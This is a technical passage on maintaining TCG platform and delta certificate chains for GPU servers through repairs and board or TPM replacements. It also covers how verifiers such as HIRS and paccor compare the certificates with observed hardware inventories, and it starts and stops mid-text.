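A delta certificate could add the missing serial numbers later with 32 modified entries, one for each module, but it is doubtful whether a newly recorded number counts as a change to the machine.

### Missing certificates in the chain

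The weaknesses of a chain are easier to see after several repairs. Suppose that the manufacturer's platform certificate is P and that three deltas follow it:

| Certificate | Base | Removed | Added | Declared GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | None | None | None | G1, G2, G3, G4, G5, G6, G7, G8 |
| D1 | P | G5 | G9 | G1, G2, G3, G4, G6, G7, G8, G9 |
| D2 | D1 | G2 | G10 | G1, G3, G4, G6, G7, G8, G9, G10 |
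| D3 | D2 | G9 | G11 | G1, G3, G4, G6, G7, G8, G10, G11 |

The verifier will detect a missing D2 because the Holder field of D3 refers to a certificate that the verifier does not have. It should not apply D3 directly to the list from D1. Doing so would raise no error, since that list contains G9, but the resulting list would include G2 and leave out G10. The verifier would then report an authorized card as a mismatch.

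The missing delta may be hard to find because version 1.1 has a field for the web address of a component's own certificate but none for that of a delta's base. Someone has to store every delta for the life of the server, and the owner is the obvious choice, since the repair company may change during that time.

The reference in the Holder field is also fairly weak because it gives the base certificate's issuer and serial number but no hash. If an issuer broke the profile's rules and signed two certificates with the same serial number, D3 would match both.

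### Two deltas with the same base

A fork occurs when two issuers amend the same certificate. Suppose one repair company replaces G2 with G10 and issues D2, as in the table. Around the same time, a second company replaces G7 with G12. Because it does not know about D2, it issues its own delta, F2, with D1 as the base.

Both signatures are valid, but neither branch matches the server. The list from D2 still includes G7, and the list from F2 still includes G2. The server contains both new cards, so it fails the comparison whichever branch the verifier uses.

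A person could easily combine the two changes here, because they involve different cards and give the same result in either order. If both deltas had removed G2, combining them would be impossible, since the list contains G2 only once. Version 1.1 has no procedure for merging branches, and a delta can refer to only one base. The best repair is probably a new delta based on D2 that records the change from G7 to G12. No later delta would then build on F2, though its signature would remain valid.

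The second company may have broken the rule that a delta must refer to the appropriate base, which would have been D2. But the rule doesn't help an issuer who can't know that D2 exists. Owners can prevent most accidental forks by giving each repair company the newest certificate and letting only one company at a time issue a delta for a server.

A dishonest issuer can also fork the chain intentionally and show different branches to different verifiers. A verifier with only one branch will see a normal chain. The profile leaves it to the verifier to handle such cases. The Trusted Computing Group's companion requirements for suppliers do not cover this, because they define what the supplier provides and not the verification tooling.

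### A swap that nobody recorded

After D2, an intruder replaces G9 with G13 without creating a delta. A verifier that inventories the server then will find G13 where the list has G9. If nobody checks until after the next repair, the outcome depends on how the repair company prepares its delta.

An authorized technician now replaces G13 with G11. If the technician reads the serial number from the old card, the delta lists G13 as removed. G13 is not on the declared list, so the verifier's check fails and the owner learns that something happened between the two repairs. But if the repair company's software fills in the removed part from the declared list, the delta lists G9 as removed and G11 as added, which is the D3 in the table. The chain is consistent, the server matches it, and none of the certificates lists G13.

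The next repair might involve a different part, with G13 still in the server. Version 1.1 can be read as requiring the delta to contain either only the issuer's own work or every difference from the base. Under the first reading, the list keeps G9, and a later inventory will reveal the mismatch. Under the second, the repair company also records the change from G9 to G13, and so signs for a substitution it did not make. The first reading is safer. A repair company that finds an unexplained part should report it to the owner before signing anything.

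An intruder who installs G13 for a week and then puts G9 back also leaves no trace in the chain. Deltas record only what their issuers knew when they signed, so a complete chain does not rule out other changes between signings.

### An old chain without its newest delta

Suppose the owner replaced G9 with G11 because G9 showed signs of tampering, and D3 records the replacement. Later, an attacker puts G9 back in place of G11 and gives the verifier P, D1 and D2, but not D3. The three signatures are valid, no link is missing, and the server contains exactly the eight GPUs on the list from D2, so the verifier will accept G9 even though the owner deliberately removed it.

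To catch this, the verifier would need a way to know that D2 is no longer the latest delta. None of the fields in version 1.1 provides it:

- The certificate number only has to be unique for its issuer. It does not have to increase, and several issuers may contribute to one chain.
- The issue date shows which of the available certificates is newest, but not whether another one exists.
- The expiry date is normally the same throughout the chain, so an old delta does not expire when a new one replaces it.
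- The Holder field refers backward to the base. D2 cannot contain a reference to D3, because its issuer signed it before D3 existed.

Revoking D2 to mark it as outdated when D3 comes out would not work either, because D2 is the base of D3. Under version 1.1, revoking a base is a reason to revoke the delta that depends on it. The Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 mentions no marker for the latest delta, though a summary could easily leave out such a detail.

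The verifier therefore needs another source to establish which certificate is newest. The simplest solution is for the owner to keep a protected record of the newest certificate for each server and update it after every repair. The verifier compares the chain with that record, so it does not rely on the machine, or on the person presenting it, to supply the latest delta. Somebody must again protect a list, but the list needs only one entry per server, and the contents of the certificates are still signed.

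### Revoking a delta or its base

After an ordinary repair, an issuer can create another delta, based on the current one, without revoking anything. Version 1.1 gives two grounds for revoking a delta: evidence that someone has compromised the certificate authority, and revocation of the delta's base. It does not mention simple mistakes. If the repair company had typed G6 instead of G9, it could correct the list with another delta, and the error would remain visible in the chain.

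Revoking a delta in the middle of a chain affects every delta after it. Suppose an attacker steals the signing key of the company that issued D2, and the company's authority revokes D2. D3 may come from a different company with a safe key, but its list depends on D2. The verifier can now rely only on P and D1, whose list includes G2 and G9, while the server contains G10 and G11. Someone has to inspect the server and issue a new delta based on D1 that covers both repairs.

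Under version 1.1, a delta "could be revoked" when its base is, so D3 might not appear on any revocation list even after its base is revoked. A verifier therefore has to check the status of every certificate in the chain, not only the newest.

A certificate can contain the address of an online service that reports its status, the address of a published revocation list, or both. Version 1.1 recommends the online service if both are available, but requires neither. Each issuer in the chain may run its own service. If a repair company closes and its service disappears, the verifier needs a policy on whether to accept the company's old deltas without a current status.

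Revoking the platform certificate invalidates the whole chain. The manufacturer can issue a replacement certificate, but it will have a new certificate number and D1 will still refer to the old one, so the old deltas cannot continue from it. The manufacturer can list the server's current parts in the replacement certificate, or the repair companies can issue their deltas again.

### Long chains and fresh certificates

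With P and three deltas, a verifier has to check four signatures, four issuer paths and four revocation statuses, and each additional delta adds one of each. Computers can do these checks quickly. It is harder to keep every certificate available and every issuer acceptable for as long as the server is in use. Recording several changes in one delta, as XYZ Integrator does in the sample, keeps the chain shorter.

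A chain can also contain certificates in different formats, since version 1.1 allows an issuer to create a delta under a newer version of the specification than its base. In NSA Cybersecurity's *v2.1 Overview*, each entry is a group of traits. If a version 2.1 delta removed G5, the verifier would have to recognize that such a group describes the same card as an older fixed entry. This will be easier the more fields the two descriptions share.

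Signing a new delta with a stronger method does not protect the older signatures on which it depends. NSA Cybersecurity's *Profile Matrix*, a guide to the kinds of certificate that paccor produces, lists RSA with SHA-256 as the typical signing method for version 1.1. For version 2.1 it adds several others, including ML-DSA-65, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. If RSA signatures became easy to forge, an attacker could forge a different base certificate.

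Alternatively, the issuer can create a new platform certificate that lists all the parts now in the server and refers directly to T1's endorsement key certificate. The verifier then no longer needs the old deltas. The issuer can also use a current format and a stronger signature, add serial numbers missing from the first list, and resolve a fork in the deltas.

But the issuer of a fresh certificate has to vouch for the whole server. The company that replaced G5 can reasonably sign for G9, but it may know nothing about the other 41 parts or the security of the trusted building block. The original manufacturer is better able to vouch for those, though it would have to inspect the server or trust someone else's inspection. A single new list also doesn't show who made each change, so the owner should archive the old chain to preserve the server's history.

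Version 1.1 does not include consolidation among its reasons for revoking a certificate, so the server could have two valid platform certificates, old and new, with different lists. An attacker could then present the old one, just as an attacker could withhold a delta certificate. The manufacturer may be willing to revoke the old certificate anyway. If not, the owner's record has to show which certificate is current.

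NSA Cybersecurity's guide lists base and delta certificates for version 1.1 and adds a "rebase" certificate for version 2.1. The guide does not explain the term, but the name suggests a new starting point for later deltas, which would give issuers a standard way to consolidate a chain.

For most servers, it makes sense to keep issuing delta certificates while the chain is complete and its issuers are reachable. A new platform certificate is worth the extra inspection when a link is missing, two branches conflict, or an important issuer is about to stop its status service.

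## Replacing the TPM or the main board

When a technician replaces a GPU, T1 stays in the server, and the certificates can still identify the server by it. A new main board may come with a new TPM. The manufacturer's platform certificate, P, then refers to a TPM that is no longer in the server, and under version 1.1 of the profile a delta certificate cannot correct this.

### Why the TPM has to stay the same

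Under version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group allows a delta certificate only if nobody has altered or replaced the TPM, its endorsement keys or their certificates. Every delta certificate leads back to P, which identifies T1. If T1 has been removed from the server, the chain leads to a TPM that the verifier cannot challenge there.

The technician can't solve this by copying T1's key to a new chip. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* explains that the private half of an endorsement key never leaves the TPM. Microsoft also advises treating the key as unchangeable, although the TPM's ChangeEPS command can replace the secret seed from which the chip generates its endorsement keys. The Trusted Computing Group forbids the issuer of a delta to use this command, because it would break the link to P even though the same chip was still on the board.

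P can also become outdated if the TPM's maker reissues the certificate for T1's existing key, because the new certificate will have a different serial number and P will still refer to the old one. This is presumably why version 1.1 lists reissue, along with replacement of the TPM, as a reason to revoke the platform certificate.

Version 1.1 lets the issuer of a delta create additional endorsement keys and certificates for the TPM and refer to them in the delta. A dishonest repair company could misuse this by referring to the certificate of a different TPM, T2. To detect this, the verifier can send one encrypted secret for each endorsement key and name the same attestation key both times. Correct answers to both show that the two endorsement keys are in the same TPM.

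### Several roots of trust in version 2.1

The Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 gives no rule on replacing a TPM, so an issuer has to check the full text to see whether the condition in version 1.1 still applies.

The answer matters most for machines with several roots of trust, which version 2.1 allows. Suppose the manufacturer's certificate names both T1 and D1, a DICE device inside the management controller. A new board replaces T1 with T2 but leaves D1 in place. The verifier can still challenge D1, and a correct response shows that part of the original machine is present. A delta that removed T1 and added T2 could use D1 to link to the manufacturer's certificate. That rule would work, but a stricter one might require every root of trust in the certificate to survive. Until the issuer knows which rule applies, a new platform certificate is the safer choice because it does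 not depend on the old one.

### Three board layouts

Whether T1 survives a repair depends on where the manufacturer put it. The table covers three layouts under version 1.1. In the third, the example server has one extra part, a control module called C1.

| Position of T1 | Failed part | TPM after the repair | Is a delta possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldered to the main board | B1 | T2 | No |
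| On a plug-in module | B1 | T1 | Yes, if the manufacturer's other claims still hold |
| On a plug-in module | T1 | T2 | No |
| On the control module | B1 | T1 | Yes, if the manufacturer's other claims still hold |
| On the control module | C1 | T2 | No |

If the TPM is soldered to the main board, the technician removes board B1 and TPM T1 together and installs board B2, which has T2 on it. The server still contains 40 of its 42 original parts, but it needs a new platform certificate that names T2 and lists every part again. The owner also needs a certificate for a new attestation key, since the old key was removed with T1.

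A version 1.1 platform certificate has no field that refers to an earlier platform certificate, so other evidence has to show continuity. The server's serial number is weak evidence after a board swap. Lenovo's *System board replacement* lists updating the machine type and serial number as a step after installation, so the new board may report the old serial number only because a technician typed it in. The 40 surviving parts are better evidence, provided both lists include their serial numbers.

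The issuer can make the link explicit by recording P's number and a hash of P as a platform property in the new certificate. Verification software may not look for this property, so the owner and the issuer have to agree on its name. A signed repair report that identifies both boards, both TPMs and both certificates would also establish the link. If B1 can still start, the owner should challenge T1 and take an inventory just before the swap, then do the same with T2 just afterward. Comparing the two inventories separates changes made during the repair from earlier ones.

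Version 1.1 permits the manufacturer to revoke P after a TPM replacement but does not require it. Suppose the manufacturer repairs the old board, B1, and sells it to another company with T1 still on it. If the first owner later looks up its server's serial number in P, it will find T1's endorsement key certificate and may encrypt its private network keys for T1. The other company could then decrypt them. Revoking P prevents this if the owner checks P's status before sending the keys.

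If the TPM is on a plug-in module, the technician can move T1 from B1 to B2, which meets the condition that the TPM is unchanged. The Trusted Computing Group gives the motherboard's serial number as an example of what an issuer may include in the platform configuration, so a delta that removes B1 and adds B2 fits the format. Continuity is also much stronger than with a soldered TPM, because the delta refers to P and T1 can still answer the challenge.

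The condition on the trusted building block is harder to meet, because B2 may come with its own copy of the first code that takes a measurement. If B2 is the same model and revision as B1 and runs the same firmware, the manufacturer's claims probably still hold. A repair company that bought B2 second-hand may be unable to confirm that, and should let the manufacturer issue the delta certificate.

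The certificates identify the server by its TPM. If the module fails and B1 survives, the server needs a new platform certificate, even though the technician replaces only one small part. Replacing the whole main board might need only a delta certificate. A thief could move T1's module to another server, and only the inventory would reveal it.

Suppose the control module (C1) holds the TPM (T1) and the management controller. Replacing the main board (B1) leaves T1 in place, so a delta certificate may be possible. If C1 also stores the first code that takes a measurement, more of the trusted building block stays in place and the delta is easier to justify.

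Replacing C1 changes the TPM, the management controller and possibly that first code in one repair. The server needs a new platform certificate even though B1, the GPUs and the memory have not changed. Those 41 parts are then the main evidence of continuity.

### HPE's Gen12 servers

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds some of its ProLiant Compute Gen12 servers in two parts, following a modular design from the Open Compute Project, an industry community that develops shared hardware standards. One part is the main board, which HPE calls the host processor module. The other is a secure control module containing iLO, HPE's management controller. According to an HPE advisory revised on 14 July 2025, the company's replacement procedure applies to six models: the DL320, DL325, DL340, DL345, DL380a and DL580.

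The advisory does not identify which half holds the TPM, so an owner has to find out for the particular model before deciding whether a repair allows a delta certificate.

After replacing either half, the technician has to bind it to the surviving one. HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM* gives the steps:

1. A user with the Administrator role and the Recovery Set privilege sends a rebind command through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers.
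2. The user requests the host module's authentication status and checks that the result is "Success".
3. The user turns the server's AC power off and on again.

According to HPE, binding creates a trust relationship between the two modules that lets the system detect an unauthorized replacement of the host module. This is useful because it works inside the server, without a certificate or an outside verifier, but it establishes less about authorization than a delta certificate from a trusted issuer. The rebind command has no payload, so the user doesn't submit a repair order or signed approval with it. A successful result shows that somebody with sufficient privileges bound the two modules.

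Someone with physical access may not find those privileges hard to get. HPE prints a control module's iLO credentials on a tag attached to the module. An intruder who installed a new control module would have its credentials, and could apparently bind it to the existing host module. If T1 was on the old control module, a verifier with the platform certificate would detect the change when T1 did not respond.

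HPE's two documents give conflicting instructions for replacing the host module. In the advisory, the technician binds the new host module to the existing control module, but *Security management of DC-SCM* states that replacing the host module also requires replacing the control module. The difference could affect the certificates because, if the TPM is on the control module, only the advisory's procedure preserves it. The advisory refers technicians to each model's maintenance and service guide for full instructions, so readers can check the correct procedure there.

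Missing credentials can also enlarge the repair. According to the advisory, if nobody can find them during a host module replacement, the technician follows a procedure for regaining access to iLO 7, but for iLO 6, HPE sends a new control module with new credentials. The iLO 6 repair therefore replaces both halves of the server, including any built-in TPM, and can require a new platform certificate where a delta certificate might have been enough.

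An HPE engineer may also finish the hardware work before the credentials arrive and leave the owner with instructions for binding the halves later. The issuer of a delta or new platform certificate should wait until the owner has bound them and the status is "Success". HPE warns that the DL380a Gen12 and the XD230 may take about 30 minutes to start the first time after either half is replaced, while the halves synchronize, so a verifier should not treat a missing reply during that time as a sign of tampering.

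Neither the advisory nor the binding instructions include a step for issuing a platform or delta certificate, so the owner has to arrange that separately.

### Who can issue a new platform certificate in the field

After a board swap, the manufacturer is best placed to repeat the security claims about the trusted building block. But it may not know which server a spare board ends up in. The engineer on site knows that, but may not have a signing key that any verifier trusts. They could divide the work in this way:

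1. The engineer installs B2 and sends the manufacturer T2's endorsement key certificate and an inventory of the server.
2. The manufacturer compares the certificate with its factory record for B2 and challenges T2 remotely.
3. The manufacturer compares the inventory with the last declared list. Only the board and the TPM should differ, and the engineer has to explain anything else.
4. The manufacturer signs the new platform certificate and then revokes P.

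The manufacturer still depends on the engineer's honesty, since T2 could answer the challenge from a different machine.

Alternatively, the owner can issue the certificate. NSA Cybersecurity's paccor can take data from hardware collection tools, then create, sign and validate the certificate, so the owner does not need to write its own software. Issuing the certificate is reasonable when the owner also runs the verifier. An outside customer has less reason to trust the owner's claims, particularly about the security of a board the owner did not design.

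A repair may not include a new certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's summary of its January 2026 supplier requirements covers certificates from the platform supplier and, optionally, a reseller. It mentions changes in transit and approved customizations, but not repairs in the field. The support contract is a sensible place to specify who will issue the certificate and how soon.

A manufacturer could prepare for repairs by issuing a separate platform certificate for each spare board that has a TPM. A verifier could then confirm that B2 and T2 belong together while the owner waits for the server's new certificate. A delta probably could not turn the board's certificate into one for the whole server, because version 1.1 requires a delta to have the same manufacturer, model and version as its base certificate.

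### If nobody issues one

Suppose the server goes back into service with B2 and T2 but no new certificate. The verifier looks up the server's serial number and finds P. T2 has a genuine endorsement key certificate from a known maker, but that certificate does not match the Holder field of P. So the verifier cannot connect the old component list to this machine, even if all eight GPUs and all 32 memory modules report the right serial numbers. A different server with those numbers copied onto it would produce the same result.

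The failure is much smaller if T1 was kept through the board swap and nobody issued a delta. The verifier can still confirm T1, and its inventory shows one difference, B2 in place of B1.

An owner under pressure to restore service might relax the policy to accept any TPM from a known maker, but that would also admit every other server with a genuine TPM. A narrower exception is to approve only T2. Microsoft describes a method in which Windows Server compares a hash of a TPM's public endorsement key with a list that an administrator manages. Adding the hash of T2's key to such a list lets the owner's systems recognize T2, but the owner still needs a new platform certificate to connect T2 to the GPUs and the memory.

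## How a verifier compares the certificates with the machine

Before comparing a repaired server with a parts list, a verifier must confirm that the list describes that server and comes from issuers the verifier trusts. Suppose a technician has replaced G5 with G9 in the example server. The server now has the manufacturer's platform certificate, P, and a delta certificate, D1, in which the repair company recorded the swap.

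### The check in order

A complete check has seven steps:

1. The verifier obtains T1's endorsement key certificate, usually by having software read it from the TPM, and follows its issuer path to a TPM maker it trusts.
2. The verifier challenges T1 with an encrypted secret to confirm that T1 itself is responding.
3. The verifier checks P's signature, issuer path, dates and revocation status. P's Holder field must refer to T1's endorsement key certificate.
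4. The verifier makes the same checks on D1, except that D1's Holder field must refer to P. The details of the server must also agree in both certificates.
5. The verifier applies D1 to the list in P. The resulting declared list has 42 entries, with G9 in place of G5.
6. Software or firmware on the server reports the parts it finds, which gives the observed inventory.
7. The verifier compares the declared list with the observed inventory.

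If T1 fails the challenge or P's signature is invalid, the verifier should stop, because it has no reliable list for this server. If only D1 is invalid, the verifier can still use the list in P, but it will report the new GPU as a mismatch.

A draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) gives a similar order, in which the verifier authenticates its input, translates it into an internal format and then appraises it. Tools vary in practice. The NIST guide by Boyens and colleagues describes how Dell's server tool checks the certificate's signature and issuer path, then challenges the management controller to prove that it holds the matching private key. If any of these checks produces an error, verification fails before the tool examines the component data.

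Intel's AutoVerifyTool lets an administrator compare the components, using a separate signed file, before verifying the platform certificate. An administrator who stopped after the comparison would know that the parts matched a list, but not that the list belonged to this TPM. According to Boyens and colleagues, both the Dell and Intel tools check the TPM by comparing the serial number of its endorsement key certificate. This check is weaker than a challenge because dishonest software could return the expected number.

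### Two differences

The comparison produces two lists:

undeclared parts = observed inventory − declared list

absent parts = declared list − observed inventory

The verifier lists the declared components that it did not observe and the observed components that were not declared. The server matches its certificates if both lists are empty. Identical entries count separately, so if the certificates declare 32 identical memory modules and the verifier observes 31, it lists one as absent.

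Before the repair company files D1, the verifier has only P. It finds 42 declared parts and 42 observed parts, of which 41 match. G9 is present but undeclared, and G5 is declared but absent. After the company files D1, the declared list contains G9 instead of G5 and matches the observed list. The table shows these results and other cases.

| Parts in the server | Certificates | Undeclared | Absent |
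|---|---|---|---|
| Original parts | P | None | None |
| G9 in place of G5 | P | G9 | G5 |
| G9 in place of G5 | P and D1 | None | None |
| G5 still installed | P and D1 | G5 | G9 |
| G9 removed, slot empty | P and D1 | None | G9 |
| G13 in place of G9 | P and D1 | G13 | G9 |
| G9 in place of G5, plus a new network card, N1 | P and D1 | N1 | None |

Counting the parts would not reveal most of these problems. An added device appears only in the list of undeclared parts and a stolen one only in the list of absent parts, while a swap produces one entry in each. If two GPUs have been replaced, the verifier can't match each new card to the one it replaced, but the comparison doesn't require this.

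The second and sixth rows look alike, although the owner approved G9 and an intruder installed G13. In both cases the comparison finds an unexplained change, and someone has to find out who, if anyone, approved it. In the third row, the empty result shows only that a card reporting the serial number G9 is in the server.

### Where the observed inventory comes from

The verifier does not inspect the server's hardware directly. It relies on reports from several sources, each of which someone could falsify:

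| Source | Parts it describes | Who could supply a false value |
|---|---|---|
| SMBIOS tables | Main board, processors and memory modules | Someone who can change the server's firmware or the identification data on a part |
| PCIe configuration data | GPUs, network cards and other fast cards | The card's maker, or someone who can change the card's firmware |
| Storage commands | Drives | The drive's maker, or someone who can change the drive's firmware |
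| Management controller | Varies by server | Someone who controls the management controller, or a part that gives it a false value |

The server's firmware prepares the SMBIOS tables. They are convenient because any operating system can read them, but they may contain little useful information. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, published the SMBIOS data of one notebook computer, in which the manufacturer was "Default string" and the product name was "To be filled by O.E.M." A verifier should treat such placeholders as missing values so that it doesn't count two different boards with the same placeholder as a match.

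PCIe is the most important source of information about the GPUs. Every PCIe device reports codes for its maker and model, but Intel's *F-Tile Avalon Streaming IP for PCI Express User Guide* describes the serial number as an optional 64-bit value. Efinix's *PCI Express Device Capability Tab*, a page about a design tool for programmable chips, lists the serial number as a value the designer enters, with a default of zero. The serial number therefore identifies a card only if the maker has given each card a different one.

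If a GPU has no usable PCIe serial number, the software has to get one from the management controller or from the GPU maker's own tools. The certificate's issuer and the verifier should use the same source, because different sources can give different serial numbers for the same card. The verifier also has to check that its inventory program covers GPUs. Boyens and colleagues' account of Intel's AutoVerifyTool lists the main board, processor, memory, drives, power supplies and several other items, but not GPUs.

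An adversary can also falsify PCIe data. According to an Intel specification quoted in Firmware Security's *Intel publishes PCIe Device Security Enhancements spec* (2018), an advanced adversary can spoof both a device's identity and its reported capabilities. A substituted card could then report the serial number G9, and the verifier would find no mismatch with the certificates, even after checking their signatures.

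An easier attack for someone who controls the operating system is to change the report after the components return correct data. If the comparison also runs on the server, the attacker can replace the verification program with one that always reports success. NIST's laboratory reduced this risk during acceptance tests by booting machines over the network into a temporary operating system. Boyens and colleagues also recommend keeping a new machine on an isolated network until it passes.

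Collecting the inventory twice, once through the operating system and once through the management controller, makes some attacks harder because an intruder would have to alter both reports in the same way. But if both reports take the GPU's serial number from the GPU itself, a false number in its firmware will appear in both.

### What a TPM quote covers

A TPM quote is the TPM's signed report of selected register values, with the verifier's nonce included. The registers hold only combined measurements, so a separate event log lists the individual ones. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log and compares them with the quote. If they match, it can check each log entry against the values it expects.

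A verifier can take the expected values from a reference integrity manifest, a signed list that the manufacturer provides. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021), a draft from an open-source firmware project, describes how the manifest is compared with the machine's log and registers. The comparison mainly shows whether the server started with the expected firmware and settings.

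A quote does not normally cover the component list. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* tells developers not to record information that could uniquely identify a system, such as an asset tag or serial number. If the server's firmware follows this advice, and G5 and G9 are the same model with the same firmware, the quote will probably have the same register values before and after the repair. A card with different firmware could change the values if the server measures the code the card supplies at startup.

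Some manufacturers may measure more than the checklist recommends. An owner can check by comparing a server's event log with the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the standard for these measurements on PCs. Without evidence of extra measurements, the owner should assume that a quote won't reveal a like-for-like GPU swap.

The National Security Agency's (NSA) verification software, Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up (HIRS), handles the quote and the inventory separately. According to HIRS's *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, the program on the machine provides a quote for the firmware check and reads hardware information for the component check. A valid quote therefore does not mean that the TPM signed the inventory.

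A quote can still make the inventory more credible. If the measurements cover the firmware, the operating system and the inventory program, the verifier can confirm that the server started the expected software. The program could also hash the inventory with the nonce and have T1 include the result in the quote. The verifier could then detect any later change to the inventory, but T1 would sign the hash even if the inventory were false.

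### Honest causes of a mismatch

Many mismatches occur even when no part has been swapped. A server that runs virtual machines often has virtual network ports, which exist only in software. An inventory program that lists every port known to the operating system will report them as undeclared parts. Listing only physical devices excludes most of these ports, but some network cards present virtual ports as separate PCIe devices.

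A part can also be in the server but missing from the inventory. If an administrator disables a built-in network port in the firmware settings, the operating system may no longer detect it. An unresponsive GPU will look the same as a stolen one. A storage controller can combine several drives into one logical drive and hide their serial numbers. In these cases, the verifier correctly reports that it could not observe the part, but someone has to inspect the server to find out why.

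A difference in format can make an unchanged component look like a replacement. Suppose D1 lists a card as "G9" and the inventory program reports it as "00G9". An exact comparison will show 00G9 as undeclared and G9 as absent. SMBIOS makes this more likely because each company can choose its own format, as Microsoft explains for the main board's product name.

Using the same component class registry for the certificate and the inventory prevents many of these errors. The verifier can also clean up values before comparing them, but it must not remove meaningful characters. If a manufacturer uses both 0123 and 123 as serial numbers, a program that drops leading zeros will treat two different parts as the same part.

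Firmware updates cause a similar problem if the component entry includes a revision number. After an update changes G9's revision from 02 to 03, a strict comparison will report the new description as undeclared and the old one as absent. A more useful comparison matches parts by manufacturer, model and serial number first, then reports any other changed fields separately. The administrator will then see one GPU with a new revision instead of an apparent replacement.

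A check can also fail before the comparison starts if the verifier lacks a certificate in the issuer path. Boyens and colleagues recommend getting the correct certificates from each manufacturer to avoid this.

Owners will probably need exceptions for differences that occur regularly, but these should be narrow. For example, a rule to prevent false alarms from virtual ports should ignore only the kind of virtual port that the server's software creates. If it ignored all undeclared network devices, it would also hide a physical network card that an intruder had added.

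### HIRS and paccor

The NSA publishes two free tools, paccor for creating platform and delta certificates and HIRS for checking them against a machine.

HIRS has two main parts, a provisioner and a server. The provisioner runs on the machine, collects the TPM's certificates and the hardware information, and sends them to the server. The server checks the endorsement key certificate and platform certificate, then compares the manufacturers, models and serial numbers in the platform certificate with those the provisioner found. If the machine passes, HIRS issues a certificate for a TPM key, and the machine can show that certificate to other systems.

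An administrator can turn individual checks on or off, so a pass is not evidence about the GPUs if the administrator has disabled platform certificate validation. The result can also become outdated, because replacing G5 does not change T1 or the key that HIRS certified. The owner should repeat the check after each repair instead of relying on the earlier certificate.

HIRS has supported delta certificates since HIRS 1.1, which added support for version 1.1 of the platform certificate profile. Its documentation lists support for version 2.0 of the profile as in development and does not mention version 2.1. It describes the software as a proof of concept for testing and development that is "not intended for production." An owner can use HIRS to learn how the checks work or to test certificates, but should take responsibility for the software's security and maintenance before making access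 to a working AI cluster depend on it.

Support for the newer profile is more advanced in paccor than in HIRS. Paccor can create certificates under versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1, and its guide to choosing a version, written by NSA Cybersecurity, recommends 2.1 for new work. A repair company could therefore use paccor to create a version 2.1 delta for G9 that the owner's copy of HIRS can't process. Until HIRS supports the newer format, a company whose customer uses HIRS should issue version 1.1 deltas.

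By default, paccor creates version 1.1 certificates. To get version 2.1, the user sets three version numbers in a settings file or in the script that generates it. According to paccor's documentation, the main certificate script will not overwrite an existing settings file, so a user who edits only the generating script and leaves the old file in place may get another version 1.1 certificate.

The two tools share a file format for hardware inventories. paccor's collection programs cover SMBIOS, PCIe and storage devices. According to its *Glossary*, they use the component class registries to describe hardware consistently. Using the same programs to create a certificate and to check the server later should reduce false mismatches, though it won't expose a part that had a false serial number from the start.

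### The NIST demonstration

NIST and several technology companies tested these methods on real machines for *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. They started with laptops and added servers in a second phase. Boyens and colleagues describe the following combinations:

| Machines | Source of the platform certificate | Verification tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dell and HP Inc. laptops | NIST's laboratory in the first phase, the manufacturers in the second | HIRS |
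| Lenovo and HP Inc. laptops from Intel | Intel's supply chain program | Intel's AutoVerifyTool and TSCVerifyUtil |
| Dell PowerEdge R650 server | Dell | Secured Component Verification |
| HPE ProLiant DL360 Gen10 server | HPE | Platform Certificate Verification Tool |
| Server with an Intel S2600WTT board | Intel's supply chain program | Intel's TSCVerifyUtil |

Seagate supplied an enclosure with three hard drives, which the laboratory connected to the Intel server. The drives could also prove their identity with their own keys. Eclypsium provided firmware monitoring, and products from Archer, IBM and Microsoft handled asset records, security alerts and repeated checks.

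The project's three scenarios were creating the certificates, checking a machine on delivery, and checking it again during use. In the first phase, the laboratory used paccor to create certificates for the Dell and HP Inc. laptops. In the second, both companies supplied laptops with certificates already installed.

To accept a machine, an administrator obtained its certificate from the machine or from Intel's website, ran the appropriate tool and added the machine to the asset database. The tools produced inventories in different formats, so the laboratory built software to convert them to a common one. An owner with servers from several manufacturers may need to do similar work.

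The repeated component checks ran on laptops. In one test, the laboratory gave Intel's tool a component file for a different machine. In another, it supplied the wrong platform certificate. Both checks failed, as they should have, and Microsoft's management software detected the failures. To test HIRS, the laboratory changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, and HIRS detected the change.

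These results show that the tools can detect a wrong certificate or a changed inventory and alert an administrator. They are weaker evidence about deliberate substitution, because the component-swap tests used wrong files and virtual hardware. None of those tests involved installing a physical part that reported a copied serial number.

Boyens and colleagues state that they neither tested all the security components comprehensively nor tried to defeat the system. They also caution that some of the tools were proofs of concept and that users should expect gaps. For the servers, the guide describes component checks on delivery and firmware monitoring during use, but not the repeated component checks it describes for the laptops. Its equipment list includes no GPU server.

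The project did address changes after delivery, because replacing a part would cause later checks to fail. It demonstrated three ways of updating the record:

- **HIRS:** In the first phase, the laboratory generated a new platform certificate and enrolled the laptop again. In the second, it used delta certificates, and HIRS followed the chain back to the original certificate.
- **Intel:** An administrator uploaded the machine's new configuration to Intel's website, and Intel's system generated new files. The laboratory did this successfully with laptops.
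- **Dell:** For servers, Dell's technicians used special tools to create a new component list, which Dell then signed with the same authority that had signed the original.

The guide describes no equivalent procedure for the HPE server. In the guide, the expected issuer of most delta certificates is the machine's owner, while in version 1.1 of the profile the expected issuers are mainly integrators and resellers. Having the owner issue them is practical if the owner also runs the verifier, because the same organization then approves the repair and decides whether to trust the record of it.

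Dell's and Intel's methods simplify later checks because the verifier can use one current list instead of a chain, but the owner has to keep the old list to see what changed. The new signature also depends on the information the technician or administrator sent, and the guide does not describe how either company confirms that the owner approved the replacement.

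## How far GPUs, drives and memory modules can prove their own identity

Any card that reports "G9" matches the entry for G9. Some parts of a modern server contain a private key, so the verifier can also send them a nonce to sign.

Suppose the repair company's record of G9 includes the card's public key, K9. An intruder later replaces G9 with another genuine card, G13, which has the key K13. The table shows the results of checking the serial number and the key.

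| Card in the slot | Reported serial number | Key that signs | Serial number check | Key check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G9 | G9 | K9 | Match | Match |
| G13 | G13 | K13 | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| G13 with a copied serial number | G9 | K13 | Match | Mismatch |
| A card with a copied serial number and no key | G9 | None | Match | No valid reply |

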